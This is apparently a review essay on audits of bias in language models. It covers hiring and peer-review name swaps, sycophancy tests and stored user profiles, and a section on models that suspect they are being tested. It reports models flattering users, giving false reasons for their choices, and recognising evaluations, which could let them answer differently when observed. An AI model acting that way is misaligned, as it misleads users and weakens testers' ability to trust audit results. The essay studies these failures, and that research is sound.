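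The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models. GPT-3.5 followed this pattern, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. Either way, a model's age isn't enough to predict which group it will favour.

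Gaebler and colleagues also ran variations that rule out some explanations for the disagreement. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities when the researchers dropped the written summary and when they supplied only the résumé. Replacing the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia also made little difference. The kind of job and the choice of names remain possible explanations.

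The form of the answer may matter too, though neither study tested this. When a model approves 91% of candidates, a name can change the decision only for the weakest ones, whereas a score from 1 to 5 can show a slight preference among stronger candidates. GPT-3.5 might therefore rate Black applicants slightly higher on average and still reject more of the weakest ones.

Invented profiles make it easy to change only the name, but they leave out much of what a recruiter would read, and some biases may appear only with realistic job context. Real applications, however, can contain details that contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues removed such details where they could, then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time, although some weaker models often failed to give a usable answer.

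Gao and colleagues also turned off the hidden reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini can do before it answers. Employers might well leave it on, so the near-zero gap may not hold in practice. Reasoning could reduce the name's influence, or increase it by giving the model more chances to draw conclusions from the name.

### Choosing between two résumés

Screening often means choosing one applicant over another. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed nine models two résumés at a time and let them decline to choose. In some pairs, one candidate had one to three more of the qualifications relevant to the job. In others, the résumés described the same qualifications in different words and included names or awards that indicated the candidates' race and gender. The correct response to these equal pairs was to decline.

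Many models picked one candidate even when both were equally qualified. They sometimes gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the two résumés had similar formats. When awards or memberships explicitly stated the candidates' identities, models wrongly chose white men over equally qualified rivals 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. Models also chose white men least often when they had to pick someone, although GPT-5 chose all groups almost equally often. The gaps shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

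A single wrong choice doesn't show that identity mattered, because the model may have preferred one résumé's wording. Wording is less likely to explain a pattern across many pairs. A greater concern is that the models may have recognised the test. Two equivalent résumés, one with an award for Black professionals, look a lot like an audit, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that current models usually describe such sets of applications as an audit. A model might favour the minority candidate because it recognises the test. Gao and colleagues showed candidates one at a time, which makes the test harder to recognise, and most of the newer models they tested still tended to favour candidates with Black-sounding names.

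In the unequal pairs, where candidates differed by one relevant qualification, GPT-4o mini chose the better candidate only 50% to 59% of the time, mostly because it declined to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 87% to 93% of the time. Applicants screened by GPT-4o mini may therefore lose more from its failure to favor better qualifications than from its bias about names. But a bias disadvantages the same group each time, while those failures can affect anyone.

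Castleman and colleagues repeated the exercise with anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. On average, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Synthetic résumés therefore seem to make models look more reliable than they would be with real applicants, though they are still useful for comparing models.

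### Papers from stronger and weaker universities

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The models read each paper's full text along with one author's name and university, wrote a review and gave a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers paired each paper with eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then compared the ratings.

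Most comparisons were ties. With GPT-4o mini and the accepted papers, the stronger university got the higher rating in 15.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 6.2%. All nine models favored the stronger university more often than the weaker one. Some reviews mentioned the university, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." One of Gemini's reviews listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because the author might lack resources. Occasionally a model judged a paper from a lesser-known university more generously because it might be the author's first.

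The effect on decisions was modest. The model QwQ-32B moved 21.4% of previously rejected papers above the acceptance line when they listed a strong university and 17.5% when they listed a weak one, so the university accounts for about 4 points of the 21.4%. Among previously accepted papers, 3.2% fell below the line with a strong university and 7.9% with a weak one.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that an author's career affected ratings more than gender did. When they compared an author with 100 papers in top venues to one with none, the experienced author received the higher rating in at least 20% of comparisons with every model and over 40% with some. The author with no papers rarely received the higher rating. Senior researchers also tended to do better than undergraduates. These are extreme contrasts, so they don't show how a model would treat two authors with 10 and 20 papers. Gender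 effects were inconsistent. Mistral Small tended to favour women, for example, while Llama 3.1 8B slightly favoured men.

A long record might justify some trust in what a reviewer can't check, as with the Nobel laureate's paper. This is a weaker defence of the preference for strong universities, because a university's ranking is little evidence of how carefully one of its members worked.

### Preferences hidden by the final rating

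A tie between two ratings can hide a small preference. Suppose a model gives a paper from a strong university a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7. For the same paper from a weak university, the chances are 72% and 28%. If the model always outputs its most likely rating, both papers get a 6, but the expected ratings (averages weighted by probability) are 6.30 and 6.28.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the most likely rating "hard" and the expected rating "soft". They could calculate both for seven of the nine models. These are the results for Ministral 8B on accepted papers:

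| Rating | Strong university higher | Weak university higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

They conclude that the soft ratings reveal a much stronger bias, which the model's later training may have masked. The rise from 4.3% to 68.6% is a poor measure of how much stronger the bias is, because it mostly reflects the disappearance of ties. With ties excluded, the strong university won 74% of hard comparisons and 72% of soft ones. This share rose for some of the other six models and fell for others, by about seven points at most.

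The soft ratings show that the preference extends to many papers whose final ratings are the same, but the preference may be small, since a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. It would rarely affect decisions at a conference that used only whole-number ratings, but it would decide many close cases at one that ranked thousands of papers by expected rating.

### Adding a blind version

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) included a blind version of each paper, which can show whether strong universities gain or weak ones lose. Comparing strong universities with weak ones can't show this. The researchers took 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, and gave four models 27 versions of each. One version had no author, and the others carried the name of a leading economist, an invented name or a university. The models judged whether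 the paper was good enough for a top journal, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table gives the average change from the blind rating.

| On the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
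| Invented female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Famous authors' names mostly raised a paper's score. With GPT-4o mini, a leading male economist's name added more than 0.30 points, the gap between papers in the top 25 journals and those in journals ranked 51st to 75th. Famous names did not affect Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores, but it gave papers lower scores when they were attributed to Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. Gemma did the same to a lesser extent.

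Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the lower ratings for leading women as a penalty compared with leading men, but differences in fame are at least as likely an explanation. The five most prominent men in economics may be better known than the five most prominent women. Also, GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama rated invented female names no lower than invented male ones.

GPT-4o mini also rated papers slightly higher under an invented name than under no name. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' estimates for this model are significant, although they say that invented names made no significant difference. This suggests that leaving out the name can affect the rating, perhaps because the model treats an anonymous paper as less finished.

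Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with the same model in *Prestige over merit*. They had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, using 40 invented names and four universities, two of them prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two less selective public ones in the same states. The model had recognised who really wrote six of the papers, so the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until it no longer did.

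Naming an author cut the reviewer's rejection rate, which averaged 6.7%, by 1.7 percentage points. Listing a less prestigious university raised it by only 0.5 points, so even those authors did better named than anonymous. However, the experiment collected 80,000 recommendations for papers with named authors and only 500 for blind papers. In 500 recommendations, 1.7 points is eight or nine rejections, so this result is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests.

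The evidence on prestige is firmer because it comes from the 80,000 named responses. A less prestigious affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1%, and the penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. Average differences by race and gender were 0.3% or less on every outcome, but the gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. All ten papers were good enough for *PNAS*, so few were close to rejection, and prestige might matter more for borderline work.

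Howell and colleagues also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same authors. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. The real figures for full-time American faculty are 53.7% and 40.8%. If GPT-4o mini shares these assumptions about women's careers, they had little effect on how it judged women's papers. A stereotype in a model's writing about people is therefore weak evidence that the stereotype will affect the model's scores.

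Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score abstracts with and without an invented CV for the first author. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs raised them. This may be partly because many abstracts already had the maximum score. In their detailed analysis, they therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring abstracts and decreases among the highest-scoring ones. But extreme scores tend to move back towards the average after any change to the prompt, so a neutral CV might have produced some of the same shifts.

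These reviewing experiments used models from early 2025 or before. Developers may have reduced the preference for prestige since then, but they have had less reason to work on it than on racial and gender bias. Howell and colleagues suggest that this explains why racial and gender effects are often small or reversed while prestige effects persist.

### Statements with a named source

An author's identity can also affect how a model judges an opinion. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, Grok 2 and Mistral Large to write short statements giving the right position on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1, once with no source and nine times with a human or an AI model named as the author, for a total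 of 192,000 ratings.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of author and judge, though it was lower on some topics, such as Taiwan's sovereignty, where R1's average agreement with Grok's statements was only 56%. Germani and Spitale take the high overall figure as evidence that the models share similar views, despite their reputations for different politics. That is plausible, but the models had all written what they considered the right position, and none had to judge a statement written to oppose that position, so a judge that agreed with any reasonable-sounding paragraph would also have scored highly.

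Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt said that "a person from China" had written the statement. R1, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, 6 percentage points on average. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok's by 14, while o3-mini's fell by less than 3. In one case, R1 rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". The reason given in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

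The explanation suggests that R1 was partly judging whether the statement suited its author rather than whether it was right. Grok did something similar when it rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 0.95 from "a person" and 0 from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that the drops reflect hostility to Chinese people. They suggest that models assume people share their government's views, or possibly that developers trained the models to follow official positions. In both cases, a dissident would get a lower score than an unidentified person making the same argument.

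The direction of the effect depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, R1 and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person and slightly less with those attributed to an American. On environmental topics, there was no visible bias against Chinese authors. Auditors who tested only one of these topics could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model, much as happened in the hiring audits of GPT-3.5.

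R1 had the largest drop even though it reasons before it answers. In the Taiwan case, its reasoning appears to have supplied a justification for the lower score. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, also showed one of the larger preferences for strong universities in the ICLR experiment. These results show that reasoning doesn't guarantee an impartial verdict, but neither study ran the same model with reasoning switched off, so they can't show whether reasoning increased the bias.

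In advice carried by the German science news service idw, Germani and Spitale recommend asking a question with and without the source and comparing the answers. One comparison would have shown the drop from 0.85 to 0, but a user would need repeated runs to distinguish the many differences of a point or two from chance.

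## Paired tests in which only the user changes

Researchers can also give a model the same poem, trivia question or quarrel twice and change only what the prompt reveals about the user, such as whether they wrote the poem or which answer they favour. These tests are harder to interpret than name swaps on a job application, because what a user reveals is sometimes evidence about the case and sometimes calls for a different reply even though the merits of the case are the same.

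### The user's own work and the user's own quarrel

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. The comments were more favourable when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and less favourable when the user claimed the opposite. Some of this shift may have been tact, because the researchers scored how positive the comments were, and people also criticise a poem more gently in front of its author.

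In later tests, models had to give a verdict. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They took 1,591 posts in which voters had cleared the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. Each model saw one version at a time, always in the first person, and had to say whether the narrator was at fault. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs.

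The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 cleared both tellers in 22% of pairs, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, which partly supports OpenAI's claim to have minimised sycophancy in GPT-5. But in a separate test, GPT-5 accepted users' unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", more often than any other model.

A model can clear both tellers without favouring the user. If it ignored the stories and cleared 69% of all narrators at random, it would clear both in about 48% of pairs (0.69 × 0.69). To isolate the user's influence, a researcher needs the same one-sided story told about somebody else. Cheng and colleagues did something close to this when they rewrote the stories in the third person to try to reduce sycophancy. They also measured how often the models' longer replies offered emotional validation to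 both sides.

| Model | Cleared both: first person | Cleared both: third person | Validated both: first person | Validated both: third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

When the stories were rewritten in the third person, the models offered much less comfort but cleared nearly the same people of blame. Most of the cases in which these three models cleared both sides therefore seem to come from leniency towards whichever side's account they were given. The rewriting may not have hidden the user completely, since some other models still answered third-person questions with "you". The cause makes little difference to a flatmate who consults a chatbot alone, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story.

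The two accounts can also differ. In one pair that Klem and Peters quote, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. The mother's version describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A judge who hears only the mother gets a reason for leniency that the teenager's account leaves out.

Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the test, extended it to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found less of this double clearing there. A result from one model is not enough to show that reasoning made the difference. R1 also reacted more strongly to a Chinese author than any other model in Germani and Spitale's experiment, so a model whose judgments are steady across users may still be swayed by the identity of third parties.

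*What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment that varied the narrator directly. In ambiguous situations between a teacher and a student, models sided with a first-person narrator in 4 of 9 responses and with a third-person narrator in none of 9. This was the largest of several contrasts, and 18 responses are too few to rely on. A firmer result is that 63 of all 72 responses used cautious words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around one interpretation. Users therefore can't take such words as a sign that the model gave the other side much weight.

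A test that collects only a one-word verdict also can't show what a longer reply would leave out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes live conversations in which the model that took the user's side mentioned the other person less often than the comparison model did, and was much less likely to suggest considering that person's point of view.

### Agreeing with the user and deferring to a source

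Users often back up an opinion by claiming to know the subject. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared this with an endorsement from an outside source. They gave eight models trivia questions with a note supporting a wrong answer. The note either credited the answer to "the verified source" or had the user claim to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of it. The table gives the percentage-point change in wrong answers for five of the models, compared with the same questions without an endorsement.

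| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

A tester who varied only the user's opinion would conclude that Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 were almost immune to suggestion. In the other three models, the user's claim and the source's claim had more similar effects. In Qwen3.5, for example, the user's claim had 85% as much effect as the source's.

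Some of the gap between source and user may come from how confident the wording sounds, because "verified" is stronger than "pretty sure". When Kumar and Chopra varied only the wording of the source's note, hedged suggestions changed the fewest answers and "verified" ones changed the most. Deferring to a verified source is also not a fault in itself. This comparison used only wrong endorsements, so it can't show whether a model that resisted them would still accept a correct one.

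The comparison also leaves unclear how much the claim of expertise added, since no user in it made the same suggestion without that claim. Kumar and Chopra cite experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues in which stated expertise had little effect, while first-person claims swayed models more than third-person ones.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the two reactions inside the models. As a model processes text, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists over prompts with the source's note and over prompts without it, and called the difference the source direction. They calculated a user direction in the same way. If h is the model's list at some point and v is a direction scaled to length 1, the intervention replaces h with

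h − (h · v)v,

which deletes the part of h that lies along v. They then checked whether the model still gave the wrong answer.

In Qwen3.5, deleting the source direction cut wrong answers by 69.6 points when the source had endorsed them and by 16.8 points when the user had. Deleting the user direction cut them by 10.8 and 41.6 points, respectively. The two effects were also separate in GPT-OSS, but only partly so in OLMo-3.1. In that model, deleting the user direction did not change deference to the source, while deleting the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, slightly more than deleting the user direction did.

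The two directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest, as an interpretation rather than a finding, that most of each direction represents the fact that someone endorsed an answer, and a small remainder represents who did. This interpretation would help reconcile their results with those of *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, in which an intervention against sycophancy also made models less open to correction from reliable sources. Weakening the shared part would reduce both sycophancy and openness to correction, while a more precise intervention could reduce only one.

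### How much of the shift is due to the user

To separate sycophancy from a response to evidence, *BASIL* compares the effect of a user's prediction with the effect of the same prediction from someone else, identified only by a common first name. The questions are about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable.

The first column of figures gives the average shift in log-odds from the model's estimate with no opinion in the prompt. The second gives the additional shift when the prediction comes from the user instead of the named person.

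| Model | Someone else's prediction | Extra shift for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50%, the extra shift would take Llama 3.2 1B to 76% and GPT-4o mini only to 52%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total movement occurred no matter who made the prediction. A test that only added "I believe" to the prompt would have counted all of the movement as sycophancy.

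The second column may understate the user's influence. A user who mentions one person's prediction and no opposing view may seem to share it, so the model may already be accommodating the user in the first column. Wording also matters, since changing "believes" to "is pretty sure" in a small follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B raised the extra shift from 0.62 to 0.86. Most of the models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

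*BASIL* also measures whether the user's opinion moves a model closer to the estimate that Bayes' rule implies, given the model's other answers. Before the user offered an opinion, the models' typical error ranged from about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the opinion changed the error by no more than 6 points, and reduced it in two of the six models.

The models don't deserve credit for those improvements. If an estimate is too low and the user happens to push it upwards, the error usually shrinks, whatever the reason for the push. *BASIL* describes this as being right for the wrong reason, but a test that measured only accuracy would still reward it.

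### Who the user appears to be

Some tests describe the user without stating the user's opinion. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of invented users, then asked questions on which people with such backgrounds often hold a particular view. Klem and Peters report that some models matched the user's views, such as political views, in more than 90% of cases, and that larger models did this more than smaller ones.

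Perez and colleagues also found that models endorsed common misconceptions more often when the user seemed less educated. The models' answers changed with the user, but not out of flattery, since nobody who asks a factual question wants a worse answer. Simplifying an explanation for someone with little schooling can be helpful, but the facts should stay the same.

These biographies were a crude test. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with their age, degree and university, and Batzner and colleagues warn that invented personas may not represent real users. They add that such tests can confuse sycophancy with personalisation, which some users want.

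The evidence on race and gender is thinner. Klem and Peters cite experiments by Maltbie and Raval (2026) in which models were particularly sycophantic toward Hispanic personas. A study with real users found no significant link between sycophancy and gender or political views, but it had only 38 participants and could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Sycophancy measured without asking people

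Batzner and colleagues reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy and found none that directly assessed how people perceive the answers, even though "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win approval. They recommend that researchers who haven't measured those perceptions use a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias". Some tests also can't distinguish sycophancy from instability, because a model that drops a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" might drop it under any kind of challenge.

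This criticism matters less for a verdict that changes with the user, because a researcher can establish the change by comparing two answers, whether or not anyone feels flattered. It matters more for warmth and validation, because one person may find a sentence supportive and another may find it fawning. Many researchers have people check their automatic graders. Cheng and colleagues' grader agreed with the majority of three annotators at least 83% of the time, but those annotators checked whether a reply fitted a definition, which is different from asking the person who received it.

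Changing the definition of sycophancy can reverse a ranking of models. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of agreement with users' factual claims and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. A buyer who wants a model that won't give in to users therefore has to decide which kind of sycophancy to avoid.

### Real users' conversations

Tests on ordinary chats are less artificial than tests with invented biographies. In OpenAI's 2024 study, Eloundou and colleagues took real requests to ChatGPT and varied the user's name. They used a language model to compare the two sets of replies, so they didn't have to read private conversations. The quality of the replies didn't differ between names. Harmful stereotypes affected roughly 0.1% of replies overall, and about 1% on some tasks with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

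A small rate can still affect many people when hundreds of millions use the product. But a name reveals far less than the weeks of conversation that a chatbot may also have stored. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this conversation history in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics from coursework to travel.

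The researchers then gave five models ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which voters had blamed the writer. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. The changes are in percentage points.

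| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had far more effect than the long conversations it summarised. One reason may be that the researchers told the models to personalise their answers when they supplied the profile, but not when they supplied the conversations. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording its instructions, without deleting users' profiles.

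The length of a conversation history can also change a model's answers. To test this, the researchers replaced each student's history with unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length. Gemini still became 9 points more sycophantic, and Llama 15 points. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with real conversations may therefore have had nothing to do with the student. Llama's figures need particular caution because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, so the researchers discarded 38% of the real histories and 55% of the artificial ones.

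The students themselves judged a second test, which partly answers Batzner and colleagues. Two models explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. Each student saw both explanations in random order and rated how closely each matched their own politics on a four-point scale. History alone made no significant difference, but when the model could guess the student's politics accurately, the ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point.

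GPT-4.1 Mini guessed students' politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The students had mostly used the chatbot for practical and academic tasks. A person's politics can therefore influence a model's explanation of tax policy even if the person never states them.

### Stored profiles

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested 13 models with more explicit user profiles. Some profiles came from Reddit posts and others were synthetic. Each listed ten attributes, including age, education, health and preferences. For each user, the researchers also wrote past conversations that were related to the question but didn't answer it.

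The percentages below are the grader's five-point scores, rescaled, not shares of answers. A score of 100% means no substantive drift towards the user's preferences, and 0% is the lowest possible score.

| Model | No user information | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 0.9% | 44.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8% | 59.5% | 41.4% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 1.2% | 52.1% | 12.4% |
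| GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 10.3% | 72.9% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.5% | 64.6% | 71.9% | 20.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest fall, from 55.1% to 0.9%. The paper's discussion attributes this fall to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that must be a mistake. In the full results, Flash fell from 99.8% to 59.5%, and the same discussion lists it as one of only two models that kept at least half of their score.

The scores reflect more than the effect of the profile. In the first column, some models scored about 50% before they had any stored information about the user. The test included Reddit conflicts, in which the question itself reveals whose side the user is on, so a model could lose points without a profile. The drop from each model's starting score is therefore a better guide to the profile's effect than its final score.

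The researchers also switched which option the user favoured in the profile, and the answer moved to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. They seem to have drawn these cases from answers that were already sycophantic, so the figure shows that the preference determined which way those answers leaned, not that a profile can reverse 94.8% of all answers.

These results look much worse than Jain and colleagues', especially for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with a memory profile, while GPT-5.4 fell from 76.2% to 10.3%. The models differ, but the differences between the tests probably matter more. A profile distilled from two weeks of coursework and recipes is unlikely to mention the quarrel the model has to judge, whereas the August profiles often contained a preference directly relevant to the question.

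A preference has less room to influence the answer to a factual question. In the earlier experiment with philosophy exam questions, a profile made little difference to how often models agreed with mistaken users. In the August tests, a profile lowered accuracy on school-level maths, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by at most 4.3%. The typical harm from a stored profile is therefore likely to lie between none and the harm reflected in Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-zero score, and to depend on how closely the profile relates to the question.

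Profiles also changed which advice people received. The researchers combined 50 invented users with 100 open-ended requests for advice, pooled all the suggestions for each request, and marked those that would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of these useful suggestions without a profile and 34.2% with one. A tailored reply may reasonably be shorter, so some omissions are harmless. It is more worrying that the model left out useful suggestions at different rates depending on the user's gender, age or physical health. Those users wouldn't know that someone else had received a suggestion they could have used too.

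Some shifts towards the user do no harm. The researchers had people rate how useful the replies were, and the ratings didn't change in proportion to the size of the shift. Someone choosing a holiday may want an answer that leans towards their tastes, but someone asking whether a policy works needs to know the objections to it, including the ones they won't like.

### The same model in an app

Most researchers test models through an API, which lets a program send text to the model directly, while ordinary users mostly reach the same models through apps. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied primarily on APIs.

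To test whether using the app or the API changes a model's judgments, Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of *ELEPHANT*'s two-sided conflicts to four models from 2026 through both. ChatGPT-5.3 found both people not at fault, each when telling their own side, 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also did so more often in the app. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often in the app (43.0%) than through the API (82.3%).

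Klem and Peters sent every prompt to the apps three times. All three results matched in 91.4% of cases, so random variation can't explain gaps of this size. They suggest that DeepSeek's app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but that doesn't explain why the same company's API version was so much less consistent. The instructions that an app adds are a simpler possible explanation, though the experiment couldn't identify which feature of an app was responsible.

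The usual tests are still relevant to a company that builds a product on the API. They don't reliably predict how the phone app will respond to someone using it, and the error can go in either direction.

### Models that suspect a test

In hiring audits and other evaluations, a model may answer differently if it recognises a prompt as a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

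That rate may not apply to a question about dirty dishes. But comparing two versions of a prompt doesn't correct for a model that treats both as likely tests. If it therefore answers both more neutrally than usual, the two verdicts will agree, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the user's identity has no effect in ordinary use.

A prompt that opens with a full biography also looks more like a test than the same question on its own. If the model answers the longer prompt more guardedly, the difference between the verdicts partly reflects the artificial wording. A biography of someone whose background is irrelevant to the question would be a better control than no biography.

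Kumar and Chopra asked for free-form answers partly because a model might recognise a multiple-choice test and default to the correct option. This risk is greater for the two-sided Reddit conflicts, which use the labels of a well-known forum and require a verdict without an explanation. Jain and colleagues made their conflicts look more natural by rewording the Reddit posts so that any of their students could plausibly have asked the question, and by placing the reworded posts after real conversations.

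Testers can also measure suspicion directly by asking the model what it thought the request was for, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. If a user cue has a much smaller effect in cases the model describes as tests, the average across all cases probably understates the effect on real users.

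## Experiments that remove identity before the model judges

Someone who wants a verdict that doesn't depend on identity can tell the model to disregard identity, or delete the identifying details before the model reads the case. An instruction is easier because it takes one sentence and doesn't require editing the case. Christian and Mazor compared the two approaches on decisions about other people and on quarrels involving the user. Instructions mostly failed, and some made the problem worse.

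### Sixty-five decisions and sixty disputes

The decisions come from a collection that Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. Each prompt describes a person and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. A language model wrote the original prompts, and Christian and Mazor found that many differed in more than race or gender. Among 60-year-old military recruits, for example, the white woman was "elderly" and the Black woman "young", so a model that rejected only the white recruit might have been reacting to the adjective. Christian and Mazor grouped prompts that should have matched except for race, and found that other words differed in 91% of the groups.

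Christian and Mazor dropped five of the 70 scenarios, including two in which "no" was the better outcome for the person. They rebuilt the other 65 from templates, so that only race, gender and the matching grammar change. Two genders and four racial groups give 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts omit race and gender and refer to the person as "they". These serve as the blind baseline.

The 60 disputes make 240 prompts, because either party can be the user and either account can come first. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model. Both are now old, and newer models' judgments may well shift by different amounts.

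### Telling the model to ignore what it has read

Christian and Mazor tried three instructions for the decisions. The table gives the mean absolute distance, in logits, between the model's answer and its blind verdict.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

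Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind verdict. A shift of 9.24 logits multiplies the odds by about 10,000. A shift that large does not necessarily change the verdict, but Christian and Mazor report that asking for the decision "if you didn't know" made a yes much more likely, especially when the blind verdict was no.

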